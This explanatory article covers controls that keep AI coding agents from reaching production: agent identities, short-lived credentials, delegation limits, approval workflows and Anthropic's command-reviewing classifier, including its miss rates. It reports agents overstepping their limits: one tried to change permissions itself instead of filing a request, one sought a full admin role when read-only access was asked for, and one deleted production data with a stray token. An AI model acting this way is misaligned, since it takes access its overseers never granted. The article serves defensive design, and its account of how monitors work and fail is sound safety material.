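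OWASP advises teams to review changes to instruction files as strictly as changes to a deployment pipeline, and not to let an agent modify its own instruction files without explicit approval. Anthropic took a related precaution in auto mode, where a second model reviews commands. Anthropic says this model takes no trust settings from files in the project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own permissions.

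A managed file in a system folder is safe only if the agent lacks administrator rights on the computer. Many engineers have these rights on their laptops, and a program running under their account may be able to use them. Running the agent under a separate account without them solves this.

An agent may also be able to change a rule indirectly. Companies often keep firewall rules and cloud policies as text in a code repository, and a pipeline applies them after each merge. An agent that can merge changes there can open the firewall without logging in to it. To find such gaps, a company can list where each rule is stored and check whether the agent's account can write there, or to anything that writes there.

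### When layers share a blind spot

Anthropic recommends using permission rules and the sandbox together, since one may stop what the other misses. The second layer adds less protection the more often both fail in the same cases.

Suppose three controls each miss one in 20 attempts to reach production. If their failures are independent, an attempt gets past all three only once in 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 times. But if all three use the pattern `*.prod.example.com`, and one in 20 attempts goes to `billing.example.com`, a production host the pattern doesn't match, they all miss the same attempts. Together they still miss one in 20, the same as a single control, and the company has three times as many settings to maintain.

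Layers are more useful when they check different things. The agent program could check the host name, the firewall could check the address, and the server could check the account. The billing server's unusual name would then defeat only the first check.

For the same reason, a company that generates its rules from a single inventory needs at least one layer that doesn't depend on that inventory, such as a firewall rule for the whole production range.

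Many of Meta's rules apply only to requests that its systems recognise as coming from an agent. The signed tokens on these requests name both the agent and the person it is working for. But when an agent asks another system to do something, the request that reaches the server may carry only that system's identity, so the rules about agents no longer apply. The other system should pass on the agent's identity, or at least refuse to do anything for an agent that the agent isn't allowed to do itself.

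### Testing that a rule still works

A rule can stop working when someone adds a server, replaces a tool or edits a policy. Meta wants to detect this by trying each forbidden action regularly, for example every day. It calls this sweep testing and lists it under future work, so the tests may not yet cover all of the company's rules.

Meta gives the example of a server-rebooting tool that agents may not use. The test runs the tool as an agent on a server outside production and passes only if the agent can't complete the command. If the rule has stopped working, the only damage is an unplanned reboot of a test machine.

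A smaller company could copy this with a short script. If the command failed for an unrelated reason, such as a network fault, the test would pass even if the rule didn't work, so the script can also run the command under an account that has permission and check that it succeeds. The test machine may also have different rules from production, so the company could set up an empty server with a production name, a production address and the standard production settings, then try to reach it from an agent's account by its full name, short name and address.

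Such tests check only the direct route. For its most important rules, Meta also uses penetration tests, in which a second agent tries to carry out a forbidden action through different paths in Meta's systems, including paths on which the agent's identity gets lost. People supervise these tests for now, though Meta hopes to automate them. Supervision seems wise, since an agent that succeeds has carried out a forbidden action. Meta hasn't published results from either kind of test.

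### Measuring friction

Rules that block too much also cause problems, because engineers look for ways around them. Meta measures the interruptions, which it calls friction, and sets an upper limit on them. It divides an agent's work into sessions, turns and actions. A session is a whole conversation, a turn is one exchange between the user and the agent, and an action is a single step such as a command. Meta tracks four figures:

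- the share of sessions each day in which a rule gets in the way at least once
- the share of turns each day in which this happens
- the share of all actions that a rule blocks
- the share of users each day who run into a rule

Meta gives no values, but an invented example shows why one figure isn't enough. Suppose 50 people use agents on two days. Each day there are 100 sessions, 1,000 turns and 10,000 actions, and the rules block 40 of those actions.

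| Measure | Monday: one agent keeps retrying | Tuesday: a new rule is too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions affected | 2 of 100 (2%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Turns affected | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Actions blocked | 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) | 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) |
| Users affected | 1 of 50 (2%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

The share of blocked actions is the same on both days, but on Monday somebody should review one agent's task and perhaps improve its instructions, while on Tuesday the rule itself needs work. When a broad rule causes too much friction, Meta usually replaces it with one that covers fewer actions or particular data. Sometimes it builds a safer interface for agents to use instead of the risky one.

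The number of blocked attempts doesn't show whether each block was right. Forty blocked attempts could be attempts to delete customer data or to read a harmless log, so someone has to read a sample of them. If the number suddenly drops to zero, agents may have stopped trying to reach production, or the rule may have stopped working. A sweep test can check whether the rule still works.

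## Giving an agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

A production server can refuse agents and still admit engineers only if it can tell them apart. Suppose an engineer, Maria, asks an agent to fix the checkout page, and the agent logs in to `web-03.prod.example.com` to restart the checkout service. It could use Maria's key, a service account that several agents share, or its own identity that also records whom it is working for.

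| Arrangement | Log entry | What the server can refuse | What the log can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows Maria's key | `maria` restarted checkout | Only what it would also refuse Maria | Someone or something used Maria's key |
| Several agents share an account | `automation` restarted checkout | Anything the company wants to keep from all of these agents | One of the programs with this credential did it, for an unknown person |
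| The agent has its own identity | `checkout-helper-7` for `maria` restarted checkout | Requests from this agent, for this user, or from this combination | Something used this agent's credential, which the issuer had linked to Maria |

### Borrowed credentials

An agent program on a laptop uses the user's credentials by default. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this as one of the old security mistakes companies are repeating with agents. Sharing credentials undermines non-repudiation, which means having enough evidence that the person responsible for an action can't credibly deny it. If an agent restarts a server with Maria's credentials, the server's log won't show whether she asked for the restart.

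The company also can't revoke the agent's access without revoking Maria's, perhaps while she is trying to fix an outage. The same problem arises if the agent reuses a connection she has opened instead of using her key, as under MIT CSAIL's rules. Borrowing does have one advantage over a shared account, because the agent can't do anything on the server that Maria couldn't do herself.

### Shared service accounts

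A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Companies often give one to an agent that serves a whole department, with enough access to do anything the staff might ask. Wing Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, describes an example on The Hacker News in which a marketing team's agent has broad access to customer data. John, a new employee with deliberately limited access, asks it to analyse why customers are leaving, and the answer includes sensitive details about specific customers that he couldn't have looked up himself. The data platform checks the agent's permissions, not John's, and the log names only the agent.

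An over-eager agent can do more damage with a shared administrator account. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an agent that was supposed to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. With a shared administrator account, an attempt like this can succeed, and the log will make it look like an administrator's decision.

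### Meta's signed agent identities

The tokens that Meta's agents send with their requests identify both the agent and its user, and a cryptographic signature lets the receiving system detect a forged or altered token. In Meta's example, an agent asks the control plane to resize a production job, a program running on the company's servers. The control plane receives the token with the request, so it can apply rules specific to that agent, and its log should record that an agent, not a person, resized the job. Meta also links an agent's steps across services into one trace, so an investigator who starts from the resized job should be able to find the other systems the agent used.

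Meta doesn't explain how its rules combine the two names. The safest method is to allow an action only if both the agent and the user have permission for it. Suppose Maria can read logs, restart services and delete tables, while the agent can read logs, restart services and open tickets. When the agent works for Maria, it can read logs and restart services. When it works for a trainee who can only read logs, it can only read logs. This rule would have kept the customer details from John, and it lets a server stop the agent from deleting a table that Maria could delete herself.

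The signature shows that the issuer linked this agent to Maria and that nobody has changed the token since. The company also needs a record of the session to establish whether Maria wanted the restart, because the agent may have misunderstood her or followed a hidden instruction in a file.

The name in the token has to be specific. If every Codex session in a company is called `codex`, investigators can't tell Maria's session from a colleague's in the log. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording the individual agent, its operator, the person it acts for, its tools, and the limits and duration of its authority. They suggest keeping this record permanently but granting access only for short periods. Retired agents stay on record so that investigators can still interpret old logs.

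The company also has to update the register when an agent changes. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, warns of "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its level of trust stays the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. For example, someone might connect a payment tool to an agent approved only to read calendars. Surapani and colleagues want such a change to require new approval. They also warn that slow registration leads people to run agents without telling anyone, so registering an agent should be easier than copying a key.

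### Issuing a short-lived credential

An agent has to prove its identity before it can get a credential. If it did so with a saved password, the password would itself be a standing credential, a problem Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox. They solve it by separating the agent's basic identity, which only establishes what program is running, from its authority to do anything.

For Maria's agent, the process could work like this:

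1. The agent program starts in a container. Separate software on the same machine checks which program is running and under which account, then gives it a short-lived identity document. SPIFFE is a standard for such documents, and SPIRE is software that issues them.
2. The agent program creates a new key pair. It sends the public key to a broker, a service that decides on requests for credentials, and asks to restart the checkout service for Maria.
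3. The broker verifies the identity document. It then checks whether the company has registered this agent, whether the agent and Maria may both restart the service, and whether a person has to approve the request first.
4. If the request passes, a certificate authority signs an SSH certificate for the public key. The certificate names an account and is valid for 15 minutes. The private key never leaves the agent's machine.
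5. The agent program connects to the server, which verifies the certificate and makes the program prove that it has the private key.
6. After 15 minutes the server refuses new logins with this certificate. Nobody has to remember to revoke it.

The broker should take Maria's name from her own login session rather than rely on the agent to say whom it is working for, because a confused agent could name someone with more rights.

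Servers need only the certificate authority's public key to check certificates, so a company with 40 servers doesn't have to copy every agent's key to each one or remove it later.

### The fields of an SSH certificate

An SSH certificate is a public key with a signed list of conditions. The table shows the main fields for the checkout example.

| Field | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | The key the agent program has just created | The program must prove that it has the matching private key |
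| Key ID | `checkout-helper-7 for maria, task 4812` | The server copies it into the log |
| Serial number | `20418` | The company can use it to find or revoke this certificate |
| Principals | `checkout-agent` | The holder may log in to the account with this name |
| Validity | 10:00 to 10:15 on 3 November 2026 | The server refuses logins outside this period |
| Critical options | A fixed restart command; source address `10.10.0.5` | The server runs only this command and accepts the login only from the jump host |
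| Extensions | None | The holder gets no interactive terminal and can't forward connections |
| Signature | Made by the certificate authority | The server can detect any change to the other fields |

SSH certificates have no separate field for the person an agent is working for, so a company can put both the agent's name and the person's name in the key ID. The server doesn't use the key ID to decide what to permit, so the broker has to issue certificates with different principals or restrictions to apply different rules to different agents.

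The certificate has no field for the destination either. A certificate for `checkout-agent` works on every server that trusts its certificate authority and has an account with that name. To limit it to one machine, the company can use a principal such as `checkout-agent-web-03` and configure only that server to accept it.

Certificate extensions are another likely source of mistakes. OpenSSH's signing tool permits terminals and forwarding by default, so the broker has to turn both off. The agent also needs a second certificate for the jump host, because that login requires forwarding.

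A temporary cloud token has a similar purpose. It identifies a role or user and expires at a set time, and the company can restrict what it permits. The provider checks the token on every request, whereas an SSH server checks the certificate only at login. An SSH session that starts at 10:14 can continue for hours after the certificate expires at 10:15, unless the company also limits session length.

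Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever has them. NIST points out that a static API key or bearer token doesn't prove the identity of the program presenting it. A standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) fixes much of this problem by tying the token to a private key. A thief then needs the key as well as the token, just as using a stolen SSH certificate requires its private key.

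### Ninety days compared with 15 minutes

A key valid for 90 days lasts 8,640 times as long as a certificate valid for 15 minutes. If a thief copies either one at a random moment in its life, the key will work for another 45 days on average and the certificate for another seven and a half minutes. Forgotten copies, such as the token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file, also become harmless once they expire.

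The ratio applies to a single credential, and an agent may need many. An agent that uses ten certificates a day, one after another, will use 900 over 90 days, valid for 13,500 minutes in total. The time during which a valid credential exists then falls only by a factor of about ten. An attacker who controls the agent's machine may also be able to request new certificates, so the company must be able to suspend the agent at the broker.

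An agent can still do harm before its certificate expires. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a 15-minute certificate lasts 100 times as long. A one-minute certificate for the root account is more dangerous than a one-day certificate that can only read a log, so the broker has to limit what a credential permits as well as how long it lasts.

Short-lived credentials also make the issuer's signing key a valuable target, because anyone who steals it can create certificates for any account the servers accept. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign intruders forged tokens with a company's stolen signing key and used them to read US government email. They took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. A company should keep its signing key away from its agents and from ordinary servers, and compare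 the certificates that servers accept with those the broker was supposed to issue.

### 1Password's survey on lasting access

Many developers still give agents credentials that outlast the task. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 1Password, which sells password and credential management, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in late May and early June 2026. Among the developers, 40% said they gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets, and about a quarter wrote credentials directly into scripts or configuration files.

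In the same survey, 33% of developers who use agents said their company had suffered a breach or security incident tied to non-human identities with excessive privileges. That category normally includes ordinary scripts and service accounts, so the figure isn't a rate of accidents caused by agents. The survey also found that 46% of developers ran agents in production, but this may only mean that the agents are in regular use, not that they can change production servers.

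1Password benefits from alarming answers because it is building a credential broker that will link each credential to a particular agent and the person who authorised it. The figure for persistent access is probably the most useful, since developers should know how they set up their own agents.

Shortening credential lifetimes to improve security may cause repeated outages if credentials aren't renewed in time. One respondent, a senior network administrator, blamed a major outage on an agent with an expired credential. The cause took a long time to find because the company had almost no logs for non-human accounts. Companies that use short-lived credentials should renew them automatically and alert someone when a renewal fails.

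### Keeping the secret out of the agent's context

An agent's context is the text the model reads when it chooses the next step, including files and the output of earlier commands. If a password gets into the context, the model may repeat it in a command, a log entry or a message to another agent. According to NIST, people often leave keys in configuration files and notes, which agents tend to read.

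A secret broker avoids this by adding the credential after the model has written the request. For example, an agent that wants to update a ticket sends the request without a token. The broker checks whether the agent may make the update, adds the token, forwards the request and returns the response. OpenSSH's `ssh-agent` is a simpler program based on the same idea. It keeps a private key in memory and signs login data for other programs, so they can use the key without reading it.

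Keeping a token in a broker hides it from the agent but doesn't protect the system the token opens. If the broker adds a powerful token to any request it receives, the agent can delete a database without ever seeing the token. The broker therefore has to check whether each request should be allowed. Project Navi LLC proposed a similar design in its response to NIST's call for comments. The untrusted agent runs in one container, the broker runs in a second, and a third holds the privileges. The agent gets a lease on specific capabilities instead of a general credential.

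The broker should add a secret only to requests for the host that the secret belongs to. Otherwise, if the agent addressed a request to another server, by mistake or because of prompt injection, the broker would send the secret there. The broker should also remove the secret from replies, since some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages.

Users can defeat the arrangement by typing a password into the conversation. The Model Context Protocol includes a feature, called elicitation, for asking the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to ask for credentials, and the protocol's guidance is not to use it for sensitive information. A separate login window that sends the password directly to the broker is safer.

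### Delegation from one agent to another

Maria's agent might ask a second agent to search the logs while it examines the code. If Maria's agent passes on its own credential, the second agent can also restart the checkout service, although it only needs to read the logs. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott argues that the second agent should get only the access its part of the work requires. Scott is head of information security at Immuta, which sells software for controlling access to data.

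Specialists call this narrowing attenuation. In the example it could look like this:

| Who | Permitted actions | Machines | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Read logs, restart services, delete tables | All production servers | Her working day |
| Main agent | Read the checkout log, restart checkout | `web-03` | 15 minutes |
| Log-reading agent | Read the checkout log | `web-03` | 5 minutes |

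Each row permits only what the row above it permits, and no permission outlasts the one it came from. If the log-reading agent needs another server's log, the main agent can't give it access, so somebody has to send the broker a new request.

A token can also record the chain. OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to a user's account, and an extension called Token Exchange produces tokens with fields like these:

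```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "log-reader-2",
    "act": { "sub": "checkout-helper-7" }
  },
  "scope": "checkout-log:read",
  "exp": 1793700300
}
```

The first `sub` is the user. The outer `act` (for "actor") is the agent making the request, and the inner one is the agent that delegated the work. The last line is the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. Under the standard, the receiving service bases its decision on the user and the current agent and treats earlier agents only as information. It therefore won't detect if `log-reader-2` has more rights than `checkout-helper-7` had, so the service that issues the token has to check for this.

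An agent can use a type of token called a macaroon to narrow its access without asking the issuer. A macaroon ends with a code that the issuer calculated from a secret key. To add a restriction such as "read only", the agent calculates a new code from the old code and the restriction, then passes on the token with the new code in place of the old one. The next agent can add further restrictions but can't remove existing ones, because it can't calculate the old code from the new one. Surapani and colleagues recommend this kind of token, provided the receiving service can interpret the restrictions.

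Narrowing each agent's rights doesn't limit what a group of agents can do together. One agent might be allowed to read customer records and another to send email. Each permission could be reasonable on its own, but if the first agent passes the records to the second, the second could email them out. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such combinations one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

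### Should agents be a separate class of identity?

Scott thinks companies should treat agents as lower-trust identities. He argues that an employee's agent shouldn't automatically have access to data the employee is allowed to see, because the agent may finish a task in a way nobody expected when granting that access.

In TechRadar's *Overcoming the biggest blocker to AI production*, Teleport's chief executive argues against creating a third type of identity for agents. A new tool just for agents would be "the worst reaction the industry could have", because engineers would have to rebuild their policies and the separate systems couldn't recognise each other's identities. The article recommends one hardware-secured identity type for people, machines and agents, with one system setting policy for all of them.

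Immuta sells data access controls, and Teleport sells a system for managing identities and access across a company's infrastructure, so both firms would profit if companies followed their advice. Neither executive offers data on which approach prevents more incidents.

Their positions are largely compatible. Teleport's chief executive also wants agents to start with no privileges and get short-lived rights for specific actions, so neither would let an agent inherit all its user's permissions. A company can keep agents in the same identity system as its staff and still apply stricter rules to the agents.

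The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, thinks existing identity systems can handle agents. Its *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) calls for distinct agent identities but shows companies how to extend their current systems instead of replacing them. Kantara had planned to extend its risk framework to agents but decided that agents needed a separate one. Agents have no fixed location, may exist for only a few seconds, and can be copied in large numbers.

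Kantara's argument is about how to assess risks, and a company can accept it without building a second login system. A single system is probably better for production servers because an administrator can see and revoke all access in one place.

### NIST's project and the IETF drafts

NIST is trying to turn these ideas into practical guidance. In February 2026, a paper by Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task, and how to connect it to a person's identity. The paper drew more than 600 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told a conference that more respondents wanted standards to evolve than to change radically, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports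 that companies answering a separate NIST request about agent security broadly agreed that its existing digital identity guidelines provided a foundation for agents but were incomplete.

In September, NIST (2026) published the final version of its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and forgery. They cover how long tokens should last and how to revoke them, for agents and other software alike. On 27 October, NIST followed with ten principles for agent identity, in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them:

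- Every agent has its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and people become involved when more is at stake.
- Its permissions are separate from its own decisions about what to try.
- It can't alter the record of its actions, and the record shows any tampering.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet all ten. It plans demonstrations, then a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI). Companies that want to control agents now will have to choose their own combination of tools.

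The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth, is developing some of the missing pieces. The table separates the IETF's published standards from work that NIST or Surapani and colleagues described in mid-2026 as emerging or in draft.

| Specification | What it contributes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | Tokens that name both the user and the agent | Published |
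| Rich Authorization Requests | Requests for one action on one resource instead of a broad permission | Published |
| DPoP | Tokens tied to a private key | Published |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | Ways for programs to identify themselves across several systems | In development |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | A way to use proof of a user's company login to get a token for another service | In development |
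| Transaction Tokens | A record of the original request that passes from service to service, so that authority can shrink along the way | In development |
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization (AIMS) | A model of agents as programs with delegated authority, which keeps track of the user | Draft |

A draft can change or lapse before it becomes a standard, so a company shouldn't make its production access depend on the details of one. Published standards already let the company issue a token that names the agent and the user, permits one action and can't be used without a private key. Those standards have no agreed way to express the purpose of a task.

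## Who approves a privileged action

Maria's agent needs approval before it gets a 15-minute certificate to restart the checkout service. That approval could come from a fixed rule, Maria, a colleague or a second model. NHIMG's *just in time access and the limits of standing privilege*, from a site about machine identities, treats the approval decision as the real control, because a temporary credential only puts that decision into effect.

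### Access on request

Just-in-time access is privilege that a system grants on request for a stated task and withdraws automatically after a set time. It replaces standing privileges, which *Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (2025) attributes to the difficulty of updating people's access as circumstances change. An engineer given administrator rights for a weekend migration may still have them two years later.

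For the checkout restart, the process could work like this:

1. **Request:** the agent program asks to restart one service on `web-03`, for Maria, and gives the number of the ticket that describes the fault.
2. **Decision:** a rule approves the request if the risk is low. Otherwise a person has to decide.
3. **Grant:** the broker issues a credential that permits only what the approver agreed to.
4. **Withdrawal:** when the task ends or the time runs out, the system removes the rights and closes any open session.
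5. **Record:** the log keeps the request, the decision and the withdrawal together. If the agent needs more time, it has to make a new request, which creates a new record, as Delinea's *What is Just-in-Time access* explains.

A ticket number is more useful than a free-text reason because a program can check it. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes how Google attaches ticket numbers to its audit logs. When support staff look at a customer's payment details, a program can check that the data belongs to the customer who opened the case. This check matters even more for an agent, because a language model can write a convincing reason for almost anything. The ticket should therefore come from a person or a monitoring system, not from the agent requesting access.

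IBM's *What is just-in-time access?* says many systems approve routine requests automatically and send sensitive ones to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Applied to the checkout fault, the result might be:

| Request | Can someone undo it? | Possible damage | Who decides |
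|---|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout log | Nothing to undo | Small | A fixed rule |
| Restart the checkout service | The effect ends within a minute | Customers briefly can't pay | Maria |
| Remove a column from the table of orders | Only from a backup | Lost orders | Maria and a colleague |
| Delete the production volume | Perhaps not | Loss of the business's data | Nobody; agents can't have this right |

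HashiCorp's *Well-Architected Framework* gives an example policy under which engineers get only temporary production access and need both approval and multi-factor authentication to use it. Using a hardware key as the extra factor also helps with agents, because an agent that controls an engineer's terminal or browser might be able to approve its own request but can't physically touch the key.

### Emergency access

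The approver may be asleep when a failure at night stops customers from paying. Many companies therefore have an emergency route that grants powerful access immediately, without approval. It is called break-glass access, after fire alarms behind glass panes. IBM recommends a tight time limit, detailed logs and an immediate alert so that the route doesn't become a permanent back door.

Someone then has to review the emergency access. At Google, a team might go through the previous week's uses in its regular meeting, according to Barrett and colleagues. Team members know the work, so they can notice when someone keeps opening a system they don't seem to need. Frequent use for the same task also suggests that the normal tools lack something, and the team can then build a safer way to do it. Barrett and colleagues warn that if the culture doesn't value these reviews, they can become a formality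 and emergency access can become routine.

Reviewers also need a record of what was done. If an engineer opens a general command line in an emergency, the log may show only that the session started. Even a full transcript can be hard to follow. For an agent, the company should at least keep the complete list of commands and their output.

An agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency itself. The agent that tried to change a dashboard's permissions because the owner was away and the deadline was near would probably have tried to use break-glass access too. A person can activate that access and then let an agent help under their supervision, with fewer rights than they have.

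### What the approver has to see

Before an agent runs a script that changes, say, an orders database, the person deciding whether to allow it needs to know the exact target, the exact change and whether anyone can undo it.

| | Uninformative request | Useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Not shown | Table `orders` on `db1.prod.example.com`, the live database |
| Change | Run `migrate.sh` | Delete the column `old_status` from 412,000 rows |
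| Undo | Not shown | Restore the 03:00 backup, which loses all orders since then |
| Reason | "Fix checkout" | Ticket 4812, which Maria opened at 09:20 |

Many agent programs show something close to the left-hand column. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, typically showing a command without its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains.

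Sometimes even the full command doesn't give an approver enough information, because the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the approver can recognise the problem only by knowing what is in the file and what the user originally said.

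Eighty volunteers each used one of four versions of an approval screen, with 20 people per version. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first version showed a short description, and the second added the exact details of the action. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a full chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but placed a short statement of the consequence above the buttons, with links to the evidence.

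| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence had an uncertain benefit of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with the stated consequence and 7 of 30 with the log.

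The study's design rules are useful for production whatever the size of the effect. The software that records the agent's actions, not the agent itself, should write the description, since a mistaken agent will describe its mistake as harmless. The approval should apply only to the change shown on the screen, so if someone edits `migrate.sh` after Maria has approved it, the system should ask her again.

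### How people treat routine prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of proposed actions if only one in 500 were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read a plan more closely than a single command. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the design.

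In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval. One common type of rule allows any Python program, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester clicked "approve".

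The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier model that reviews commands in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many times the two disagreed, so the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Testers blocked | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
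| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Using human review after the classifier would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so inattentive human review adds very little to the classifier.

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading because nearly every prompt is harmless. Some of it may instead occur because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

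The experiment is also limited because Anthropic was testing its own product a few weeks before making it the default. The testers were not guarding their own systems, and an engineer responsible for a database would probably be more careful. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study blocked 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest description, perhaps because half of all their requests were unsafe. A reviewer who sees one dangerous command in a long session has little reason to expect it. The 13.6% figure is probably too low for an engineer protecting a production database, but a gap of 800 cases to six is too large to dismiss.

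### The classifier that replaces the user

Most actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. Anthropic lets Claude read and search files and edit code inside the project without a check, since version control can undo an edit. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier unless a narrow rule from the user permits them. Auto mode suspends rules that would permit almost any command.

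The classifier then works in two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no, without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter blocks the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

This keeps the cost down because the slower check runs only on the small share of actions that the filter stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also withholds the output of commands and the contents of files, where an attacker might have planted instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel job `abc123` and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic tried including the withheld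 material, but the classifier then did worse on over-eager actions.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the session instead.

Delegation needs a separate check because the second agent receives its task as if a user had written it, so anything in the task looks authorised. The classifier reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the real user asked for. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the main agent.

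Anthropic describes a case in which one of its staff asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control. A classifier blocked the assignment because the role went far beyond the request.

### Production deployments in auto mode

Auto mode blocks production deployments by default, but a user can override the block with an explicit request. According to Anthropic, the request has to describe the exact action. "Deploy version 2.4 to production" would probably be enough, but "get the fix out" would not. The same rule applies to other destructive actions, so "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

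The user's message therefore serves as the approval, and the user may write it before the change exists. Maria can ask for a deployment at nine o'clock, and the agent may then add a database migration that she has never seen. The classifier might notice, but nothing guarantees that she will see the final change. For production, a company should add a rule that always asks:

```
{
  "permissions": {
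    "ask": ["Bash(terraform apply*)"]
  }
}
```

Terraform creates and changes cloud infrastructure from text files, and its `apply` command makes the changes. If a rule requires approval for `terraform apply`, Claude Code checks that rule before the classifier and shows a prompt even in auto mode. Like other rules based on a command's text, it can miss the same action when the command is written differently, so Anthropic recommends a hook for a firmer check.

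Two configuration mistakes can remove the default protection:

- **Replacing the list:** the setting `soft_deny` holds the actions that auto mode blocks unless the user asks for them. A company that writes its own list and leaves out the entry `$defaults` loses all the built-in ones, including the block on production deployments.
- **Personal exceptions:** a developer can add an exception that overrides the company's entry in this list. If an action must never run, the company should ban it in the managed permission settings, which apply before the classifier.

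### Error rates

Anthropic published its first test results in March 2026. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real over-eager actions, each of which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a month and 20 of them are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would miss 17% of the dangerous actions, or about 3, and block 0.4% of the 9,980 harmless ones, or about 40. It would stop about 17 dangerous actions, so roughly 30% of its blocks would be justified. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. In this example, it would miss about one dangerous action but block almost 850 harmless ones, which is why Anthropic added the slower stage.

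The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. One way to find the plausible range is to look for the true miss rates *p* at which a result of 9 in 52 would lie exactly 1.96 standard errors away:

|9/52 − *p*| = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/52)

The solutions are 9.4% and 29.7%, so the data are consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%, or two to six misses in the example. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The 52 actions don't include dangerous ones that nobody at Anthropic noticed, and the classifier might do worse on those.

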